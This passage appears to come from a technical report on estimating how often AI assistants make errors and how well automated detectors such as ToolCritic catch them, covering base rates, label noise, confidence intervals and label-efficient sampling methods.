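Other collections label whole conversations by how they end. In BETOLD, a set of appointment bookings, a conversation counts as a failure if, for instance, the user hangs up or asks for a human. If the user leaves happily with a ticket for the wrong date, the conversation would not count as a failure.

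De Negri and colleagues' study of repetition loops has a rate closer to the natural one, because they sampled responses without rebalancing them. On the main test prompts, loops occurred in 3.2% of Apertus's responses, 7.8% of Llama's and 8.6% of Mistral's. On programming and medical prompts from two other sources, the rates were 7 to 16 times lower, at 0.2%, 1.1% and 1.1% respectively.

The best recent figures for a deployed assistant come from *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), a small company's preprint about an assistant that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Two people independently read 80 test conversations. One flagged 15 and the other flagged 9, including 8 that both flagged. Of the eight that only one reader flagged, seven had real defects, so at least 15 conversations (19%) contained a defect. If each of those had one faulty turn, and conversations averaged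 seven turns, 2.7% of turns were faulty. The true rate for ordinary customers is probably lower, because the program that generated the conversations favoured difficult requests such as cancellations and dietary restrictions.

| | Share of turns | Share of dialogues, runs or responses |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed by the test's design** | | |
| ToolCritic's rolled-out test | 6–9% (estimate) | 50% |
| Conversations Gone Awry | No labels per turn | 50% |
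| Who&When | No rate for successful runs | 100% |
| **Observed in test sets** | | |
| Dialogue breakdown, English | About 65% | – |
| Dialogue breakdown, Japanese | About 47% | – |
| WebArena runs in PrefixGuard's test | – | About 78% |
| Repetition loops, main prompts | – | 3.2–8.6% |
| Repetition loops, other prompts | – | 0.2–1.1% |
| **Measured on assistants** | | |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model | 23% flagged by ToolCritic | 86% unsuccessful |
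| Coffee-ordering assistant, 2026 | About 2.7% (estimate) | At least 19% |

Error rates also change as developers repair a system. The ordering assistant failed to respond in 121 of 381 conversations in an earlier batch, but in none of the 220 in a later batch.

Some evidence suggests that errors are sparse within a conversation. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) had three language models rate each turn of failed dialogues and agent runs for its relevance to the failure. Across five collections, only 4.7% to 11.3% of turns were rated highly relevant, and the first such turn came, on average, 59% to 84% of the way through. ToolCritic's planted errors, by contrast, fall near the middle on average. But relevance to the failure is an imperfect measure of error, because an assistant can make mistakes that don't affect how the conversation ends.

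ToolCritic's 7% base rate is well above the 2.7% estimated for the ordering assistant. At 2.7%, ToolCritic's recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 59% instead of 80%. The 7% base rate is also well below the 23% of turns that ToolCritic flagged when Hamad and colleagues tried it on a real assistant.

### ToolCritic on real replies

For that experiment, they used the test dialogues of Schema-Guided Dialogue and had Claude 3 Sonnet play the assistant. The user's messages are fixed recordings, so they stop making sense once the new assistant departs from the original conversation. The researchers avoid this by restoring the correct history at every turn:

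1. The assistant receives the original conversation up to the user's latest message and writes the next reply.
2. ToolCritic checks the reply. If it raises an alarm, the assistant revises the reply once.
3. The researchers score the result, then discard it. At the next turn, the history again contains the original reply.

If Claude searches for a bus too early at turn 2 of the bus booking, ToolCritic can flag the search. But in the history at turn 3, the assistant correctly asked for the date instead.

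ToolCritic's feedback raised the share of successful dialogues from 14% to 28% for Claude and from 7% to 11% for Mistral Large 2. A dialogue counted as successful if the model made every necessary tool call correctly and made no unnecessary call that changes something, such as a purchase.

These results don't fit the assumption that errors are rare. If 7.1% of replies were faulty and errors were independent, about half of all nine-turn dialogues would contain no errors. By the same calculation, a success rate of 14% corresponds to an error in about one turn in five. That probably overstates the error rate, because a call counts as wrong when its details differ from the recorded ones, even if they are reasonable.

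Restoring the history also removes errors that follow from earlier ones. In a live conversation, Claude would have to continue from its premature search, and Laban and Hayashi found that models that go wrong rarely recover. The error rate in live use could therefore be higher than in this experiment.

### From the alarm rate to the error rate

The 23% is an alarm rate, which includes false alarms and leaves out missed errors. If A is the share of turns flagged, then

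A = πR + (1 − π)F,

where π is the unknown base rate. Solving for π gives

π = (A − F) / (R − F).

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula, published in 1978 for medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models, with R and F measured on examples that people have labelled. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the formula requires R to be greater than F, because otherwise the detector is no better than guessing.

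With A = 23%, R = 90% and F = 1.73%, the estimate is 0.2127 / 0.8827, or about 24% of turns. True positives would then make up 0.241 × 0.9 = 21.7% of all turns, which is about 94% of ToolCritic's alarms on Claude's replies.

A small mistake in F can change the estimate greatly when errors are rare, but hardly changes it when they are common. The next table assumes a recall of 90%.

| Alarm rate | Estimate if F = 1% | Estimate if F = 1.73% | Estimate if F = 2% |
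|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 24.7% | 24.1% | 23.9% |
| 3% | 2.2% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| 2% | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0% |

The estimate also becomes unstable when R and F are close together, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes. It fails for a detector that never raises an alarm, because with A = 0 the formula gives zero or a negative number. For example, the ordering assistant's automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in a batch where human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. In another batch, a language model noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate responds only to crashes and a few fixed checks, so these notes could not trigger it.

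The most doubtful step is applying R and F measured on one set of items to another set. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the formula to a model that judged whether pairs of review comments were similar. Its R of 61/70 and F of 3/94 came from a set that contained no pairs of two human reviews, but the researchers also used them for such pairs, an assumption they call "plausible but untested". The ToolCritic calculation relies on a larger assumption, because it applies rates measured on errors that one model planted to errors that another made by itself.

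### A hand count that disagrees

Hamad and colleagues also examined 100 of Claude's dialogues by hand and sorted the effects of ToolCritic's feedback into six categories. They report only percentages, but the percentages are consistent with counts out of 45 turns.

| Outcome | Percentage | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| No noticeable difference | 28.89% | 13 |
| Made a faulty reply correct | 26.67% | 12 |
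| Made a correct reply better | 26.67% | 12 |
| Made a correct reply faulty | 6.67% | 3 |
| Missed an error | 11.11% | 5 |
| Caught an error without fixing it | 0% | 0 |

ToolCritic presumably raised no alarm on the five missed errors, which leaves 40 alarms. Only 12 of these clearly concerned a faulty reply. The other 28 are in categories for replies that were already correct or that the revision didn't improve. Precision is therefore 30%, far below the calculated 94%, and recall is 12 out of 17, or 71%. Counting the replies that ToolCritic "made better" as faulty raises precision to 60%.

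Applying these proportions to the 23% alarm rate gives very different estimates from the first calculation:

| Source of the error counts | Precision | Recall | Estimated base rate | Estimated false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 94% | 90% | 24% | 1.7% |
| Inspection, improved replies count as faulty | 60% | 83% | 17% | 11% |
| Inspection, improved replies count as correct | 30% | 71% | 10% | 18% |

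The inspection is weak evidence by itself. One hundred dialogues of typical length contain about 735 to 1,020 turns, so an alarm rate of 23% would produce roughly 170 to 235 alarms, not 40. Seventeen errors are also too few to explain why most dialogues fail. So the 45 turns are probably only some of the turns that ToolCritic flagged or should have flagged, and they may not be typical of the rest.

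Even so, all three estimates put Claude's error rate above the 7.1% in the rolled-out test, so the test made errors too rare for this assistant. The estimates differ mainly on false alarms, and the inspection suggests that ToolCritic may raise many more on real replies than on the test dialogues.

### How planted errors differ from natural ones

One possible reason is that the clean and faulty replies may differ in style, since crowd workers worded the clean ones and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the faulty ones. Claude could copy the original wording for some error types but had to write new sentences for others, such as an invented list of departures. A detector could partly learn to flag replies that sound like Claude. Such a detector would raise many false alarms when a Claude model writes every reply.

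To test whether a detector is responding to the writing style of the model that inserted the errors, researchers can ask that model to rewrite correct replies without adding an error. If the detector flags the rewritten replies more often than the originals, it is responding to the style.

The mix of errors also differs. The planted test has equal numbers of all eight error types, but in Claude's replies ToolCritic detected premature tool calls most often, followed by wrong arguments. When trained on the full data, ToolCritic performed similarly on most types, so this difference alone probably changes recall only slightly.

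Natural errors can also fall outside the planted types. Zhang and colleagues found 30 recurring problems in the ordering assistant. Half concerned its record of the order, its confirmation step, its recovery from misunderstandings, or safety. In one test, the user mentions a dairy allergy and asks to confirm the order anyway. Placing the order could be a correct tool call with correct arguments, but a careful assistant would first check the cart for dairy. Hamad and colleagues found no errors outside their eight types in the dialogues they inspected, but those dialogues cover simpler bookings and searches.

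The two readers agreed on eight defects in the ordering assistant, and both classified seven of them as problems that require comparing turns, such as a "confirm my order" that refers to an offer made three turns earlier. Neither of ToolCritic's tests includes errors that follow from an earlier mistake.

### Easy turns lower the false positive rate

Some correct replies are easier to mistake for errors than others. A goodbye, for example, contains almost nothing that a detector of tool errors could flag. In the worked example, 1,080 of the 4,680 correct turns open or close a dialogue (720 in the clean dialogues and 360 openings in the error dialogues). If ToolCritic never raises a false alarm on those turns, all 81 false alarms fall on the other 3,600, where the false positive rate is 2.25% rather than the 1.73% across all correct turns.

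An operator whose assistant doesn't make small talk would see the higher false positive rate. At a base rate of 1%, precision would be 29% instead of 34%. Reporting the false positive rate separately for turns with and without a tool call would help such an operator, although some errors consist of failing to call a tool.

### When the labels miss errors

Incomplete test labels can also make a good detector look bad. Suppose 10,000 turns include 100 labelled errors and 99 that the annotators overlooked. A detector catches 90% of both groups and never flags a correct reply.

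| | Measured with the labels | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms that count as correct | 90 of 179 | 179 of 179 |
| Precision | 50% | 100% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 0.9% | 0% |

The annotators were wrong about only 1% of the turns they marked as correct, but these mistakes halved the measured precision. On a balanced test with the same rate of mislabeling, measured precision would still be 99%.

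These annotators found about half of the errors, which is realistic for people looking for rare defects. In the ordering study, the two readers found 15 defective conversations between them, and one reader missed six or seven of them.

The same problem could affect ToolCritic's published precision of 80%, because Hamad and colleagues treat every original reply in the collection as correct. If 1% of the 4,680 supposedly correct turns in the worked example contained real errors, and ToolCritic caught 90% of them, 42 of its 81 apparent false alarms would be correct detections, and its true precision would be 90%.

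Labels can also mark the wrong starting point for an error. Reviewers who checked the loop onsets for De Negri and colleagues found that the labelling model had placed 10 of the 139 onsets in Apertus responses 380 to 1,250 tokens too late. An alarm raised after one of these loops had begun could therefore count as an early warning.

### Checking the alarms again

One remedy is to have someone reread every turn where the detector raised an alarm but the labels show no error. In the example, a reviewer would read 89 turns, find a real error in each, and correct the precision to 100%. This takes little work because there are few alarms.

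But it corrects the labels only where this detector raised an alarm. The 10 unlabelled errors the detector missed stay unlabelled, so its recall appears to be 179 out of 189, or 95%, when it is really 90%. The corrected labels are also unfair to other detectors. Suppose a second detector also catches 90% of all errors without false alarms, but its misses are unrelated to the first one's. On the corrected labels, it would have a recall of 90% and a precision of 95%, and would look worse than the first on both measures.

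Reviewers may also be inclined to agree with an alarm, especially one with a persuasive explanation. In the ordering study, the two readers of the 80 conversations therefore saw only the transcripts, without any automatic scores or notes. To avoid favouring any monitor, De Negri and colleagues had reviewers read all 1,024 test responses that had reached the length limit and received a verdict from the labelling model, whether or not a monitor had flagged them. The reviewers overturned 17 of the 1,017 verdicts of "loop" and found one loop among the other seven responses. Responses that ended on their own count as healthy without review, so an alarm on one that looped and then recovered still counts as false.

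A reviewer who can't read every turn should reread the alarms mixed with a random sample of the turns that no detector flagged, without knowing which are which. In the example, a sample of 1,000 would cover about a tenth of the unflagged turns, so it would contain about one of the 10 errors still missing from the labels. Each error found in the sample would then count as about ten when estimating recall.

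## How many examples a trustworthy score needs

Every rate in a test report is an estimate from a limited number of items. ToolCritic's recall of 90% would be a little different on another set of dialogues. How different it might be depends on the number of errors in the test, which can be tiny even when there are many turns.

### Errors set the limit

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting a standard error with every score. For a share p measured on n independent items, it is

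standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n).

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value in about 95% of tests.

For recall, n is the number of errors. The 5,040-item example has 360 errors, so a recall of 90% has a margin of error of ±3.1 percentage points. Each of the eight error types has only 45 errors, so the same recall on a single type has a margin of ±8.8 points. If the detector scored 95% on one type and 85% on another, the gap could easily be due to chance.

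Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show that the number of labels needed to measure recall is inversely proportional to the base rate:

turns to label = 1.96² × R(1 − R) / (margin² × π).

These are the requirements for a recall of about 90%:

| Margin | Errors needed | Turns at a base rate of 7.1% | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 35 | 490 | 3,500 | 35,000 |
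| ±5 points | 139 | 1,950 | 13,900 | 139,000 |
| ±3 points | 385 | 5,390 | 38,500 | 385,000 |

At a base rate of 0.1%, finding even 100 errors requires labelling about 100,000 turns. At one minute per turn, this takes roughly 1,700 hours and gives a margin of error of ±6 points.

Comparing two detectors takes fewer labels if both run on the same items, because detectors tend to catch and miss the same errors. Suppose one catches 90% of the 360 errors and the other 86%. If the researcher treats the two results as unrelated, the difference of 4 points has a margin of ±4.7. With a correlation of 0.5 between the results, Miller's formula for paired differences gives a margin of ±3.4, so the first detector is probably better.

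### No false alarms in 3,000 turns

The standard formula fails when a detector makes no mistakes, because it gives a standard error of zero. A detector with a true recall of 74% would catch ten errors out of ten about 5% of the time, so a perfect score on ten errors doesn't establish that recall is 100%.

For false alarms there is a simple substitute, the rule of three. If the true false positive rate is F, the chance of no false alarm in n independent clean turns is (1 − F)ⁿ. The upper limit is the F at which this chance falls to 5%:

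1. (1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05
2. n × ln(1 − F) = ln 0.05, which is about −3
3. For small F, ln(1 − F) is close to −F, so F ≈ 3/n.

A detector with no false alarms in 3,000 clean turns may therefore still have a false positive rate of 0.1%. That is more than four times the 0.0225% allowed by the earlier target of 80% precision at a base rate of 0.1%. To show that it stays below that limit, a detector would need about 13,300 clean turns without a false alarm. Dubey's program for recalculating totals raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, but it could still raise them in almost 5% of such runs.

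### Why nine prefixes are not nine tests

These formulas assume independent items, but the prefixes of one dialogue share most of their text, so false alarms tend to cluster.

Suppose each dialogue supplies m items, and the results of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of the dialogue's total then has m terms for the single items and m(m − 1) terms for the pairs, each pair contributing ρ times as much as a single item. Compared with independent items, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

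design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With nine prefixes and a correlation of 0.3, it is 1 + 8 × 0.3 = 3.4. The 4,680 correct replies in the worked example then carry as much information as about 1,400 independent ones. The margin on the false positive rate of 1.73% grows from ±0.4 to ±0.7 points. (This slightly overstates the problem, because the error dialogues supply only four correct replies each. Allowing for that gives a design effect of 2.9.)

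The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, since Hamad and colleagues don't report one, but Miller's measurements make it plausible. MGSM, a mathematics test, has 2,500 questions, made up of 250 problems in ten languages. When Miller accounted for the grouping of questions by problem, the standard error was 1.88 times as large, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for the grouping by passage made the standard error 3.05 times as large.

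There are two common remedies. The first is to resample whole dialogues:

1. Draw 360 error dialogues and 360 clean ones at random from the test, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep all the prefixes of each.
2. Calculate recall, precision and the false positive rate on this new set.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. For each measure, take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

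The second is the clustered standard error, which Miller recommends. For the false positive rate, it works like this:

1. Give each correct reply the value 1 − F if the detector flagged it and −F if it didn't.
2. Add up the values within each dialogue.
3. Square these totals, add the squares, take the square root and divide by the number of correct replies.

False alarms in the same dialogue add up to a large total, and squaring that total widens the interval. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, implements this method and related ones in tested code that works directly on a table of test items.

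Neither remedy works if there were no false alarms, since every resample would also have none. Applying the rule of three to dialogues rather than turns is then safer. If 3,000 clean turns come from 333 dialogues, the upper limit on the share of dialogues with a false alarm is 3/333, or 0.9%.

The problem within dialogues does not affect recall, because each error dialogue has only one faulty reply. But the errors may still be related in other ways. Hamad and colleagues used 40 tools, so many of the 360 errors must share a tool. A researcher estimating how the detector would do on new tools should resample tools, and 40 is a small sample.

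### Label every alarm and a sample of the silence

An operator with a live stream can avoid most of the labelling by using the detector's output to choose which turns to label. Suppose a detector flags 2,000 of 1,000,000 turns. People label all 2,000 and find 900 real errors, so precision is 45%. They also label a random sample of 5,000 of the 998,000 unflagged turns and find one error.

Each sampled silent turn stands for 998,000 / 5,000, or about 200 turns. The one error in the sample therefore represents about 200 missed errors, and recall is 900 / (900 + 200), or 82%. Without the weight, recall would appear to be 900 / 901, or 99.9%.

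The 82% recall estimate is very uncertain because it depends on a single error. At 95% confidence, finding one error is consistent with an expected count between 0.025 and 5.6. The detector may therefore have missed between 5 and 1,100 errors, which puts recall between 45% and 99%. If the sample had contained no errors, then by the rule of three, the detector could still have missed up to 600, and recall could be as low as 60%. Narrowing the interval takes a much larger sample. With 25 errors in 125,000 silent turns, it would run from about 75% to 87%.

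The other results are much more certain. The false positive rate is 1,100 out of roughly 999,000 correct turns, or 0.11%, and hardly changes with the number of missed errors. If the operator had instead labeled 7,000 randomly chosen turns, only about 14 would have been alarms, and the margin of error for precision would have been about ±26 percentage points.

Some teams label only the alarms. This gives precision but not recall, because every missed error is in a turn that raised no alarm. If a detector finds 900 real errors, the labelled alarms can't show whether it missed 9 others or 9,000. They can still be used to rank detectors by recall. If a second detector finds 1,080 real errors in the same stream, its recall is 1.2 times that of the first, however many errors the stream contains.

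### Sampling by score

Some silent turns are more suspicious than others. If the detector gives scores, the operator can use them to divide the silent turns into groups, called strata, and label more of the turns that nearly set off an alarm. The operator then weights each label according to its stratum.

Suppose 160 of the 200 missed errors are among the 8,000 silent turns with the highest scores, and the other 40 are scattered over the remaining 990,000. The table shows how much the estimated number of missed errors would typically vary (its standard deviation) with 5,000 labels.

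| Labels in the high-score group | Labels in the low-score group | Typical error in the estimate of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| No groups, 5,000 at random | – | 199 |
| 40 | 4,960 (in proportion to size) | 198 |
| 2,500 | 2,500 | 127 |
| 750 | 4,250 | 104 |

The split in the last row is close to the best possible one, Neyman allocation, which gives each stratum labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its outcomes. The last row's split does as well as about 18,000 randomly chosen labels. Most of the labels still go to the low-score group, because each error found there represents hundreds of others.

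In practice, nobody knows the standard deviations beforehand. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) uses how much a model's answers vary in meaning to estimate where they are high. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested a rule that uses a judge model's confidence instead. The rule reduced the mean squared error for 13 of 19 question-answering systems, by half in one case, but raised it by 72% for another system. The judge model had rated the answers in that system's top stratum as almost certainly good, so the rule cut the stratum's labels from 25 to five, but people accepted only 77% of those answers.

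Liu and colleagues therefore recommend proportional allocation as a starting point. On their eight comparisons of human preferences, sampling without score strata gave an error 7% to 62% higher than proportional allocation did. But the outcomes in those tests are common. For rare errors, proportional allocation gains almost nothing (second row of the table), and the operator has to accept some of the risk of unequal allocation.

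### Adaptive sampling and its weights

Importance sampling extends the idea by giving each item its own chance of selection. If an item's chance is p under ordinary random sampling and q under the new scheme, its label gets the weight p/q. The weights remove the bias from deliberately picking suspicious items, as long as every item that could affect the result has some chance of selection.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested this on a commercial classifier that was wrong on 0.44% of 342,035 items. A random sample of 500 would contain about two mistakes. They measured efficiency as the mean squared error of random sampling divided by that of each method, for estimates of the classifier's error rate:

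| Method | Efficiency with 500 labels | With 2,500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Strata | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Importance sampling | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Both combined | 6.3 | 4.5 |

The gains depend on the scores. On a small breast-cancer dataset with 50 labels, importance sampling was slightly less efficient than random sampling (a ratio of 0.92), but combining it with strata raised the ratio to 1.65.

Very large weights are the main danger. Suppose the 40 low-score errors each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection. About 99.6% of samples will contain none of them and give an estimate of zero, while the rest will usually contain one and give an estimate of 10,000. The average over many samples is correct, but almost every individual estimate is wrong. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports both kinds of failure for an importance-sampling method. Its method,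 ALE, labels one batch of 1,024 outputs at a setting chosen by a search that needs no labels, and its estimates tracked direct counts down to a few failures per 100,000 outputs. ALE requires generating new outputs, so it wouldn't help with a log of past conversations.

Adaptive sampling updates the selection probabilities as labels arrive. Marchant and Rubinstein's version has four steps:

1. Use the detector's scores as a first guess at which items are positive.
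2. Draw a small batch, favouring the items whose labels should reduce the uncertainty most.
3. Label the batch and record each item's weight.
4. Update the guess and repeat until the labels run out.

Marchant and Rubinstein tested their adaptive sampling method on seven datasets, including one of 53,753 pairs of product records with about one true match per 1,075 non-matches. On that dataset, random and proportional stratified sampling had at least ten times the mean squared error of the methods that favoured informative items. Adapting the sampling helped little when the initial scores were already accurate. Their earlier method, described in *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS* (2017), reduced the number of labels by up to 83% with no loss of accuracy.

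Confidence intervals for adaptive estimates need to be calculated carefully. Liu and colleagues used a first round of labels to decide how to allocate the rest, then pooled both rounds. Their nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

### A model judge and a few human labels

A language model can judge every turn cheaply while people label a small sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* compares the Rogan–Gladen correction with a method called PPI++, which starts from the human result:

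error rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in the stream − judge's rate in the sample).

Suppose a judge flags 2.0% of 1,000,000 turns. In a random sample of 5,000, people find 40 errors (0.8%), and the judge flags 110 turns (2.2%), including 36 of the 40 errors. Flagged turns are slightly overrepresented in the sample, so the 0.8% estimate of the error rate should be lowered by an amount that depends on the factor λ.

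| Method | Estimated error rate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only (λ = 0) | 0.80% | ±0.25 points |
| Full correction (λ = 1) | 0.60% | ±0.34 points |
| Best λ, about 0.33 | 0.73% | ±0.21 points |

The full correction is worse than ignoring the judge, because the judge's 74 false alarms add more noise than its 36 hits remove. With the best λ, the judge's million verdicts help about as much as 2,000 extra human labels would. That gain is modest, and dividing the items into strata may capture much of it anyway. After Liu and colleagues divided their items into ten score groups, the best linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%.

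*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* estimates the error rate, the judge's recall and its false positive rate together. It chooses the values that best explain all the labels, but keeps the judge's two rates within ranges taken from the human sample. This adds a little bias but reduces variance. The method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods, and up to about 30% lower when it also used strata. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

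This method is also less precise when errors are rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, a human sample of 1,000 turns contains one error on average. Even if the judge catches that error, the method's range for the judge's recall is 35% to 94%.

Sometimes an operator only needs to know whether the error rate is below a limit α. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts that limit into one on the judge's alarm rate, F + (R − F)α. For a judge with the worked example's rates and a limit of 1%, the alarm rate must be below 2.6%. An assistant that made no errors would produce an alarm rate of 1.7%. The difference is 0.9 points, only slightly more than the margin of error on F, which was ±0.7 points after allowing for clustering. The human sample must therefore contain enough clean dialogues to measure F precisely, as well as enough errors to measure R.

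An operator who replaces the assistant needs new human labels, even if the judge stays the same, because the judge's error rates can differ between assistants. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, one judge's recall minus its false positive rate was 0.38 on one model's answers to biology questions and 0.09 on another's. Sharing the calibration between models could make the better model look worse with apparent confidence.
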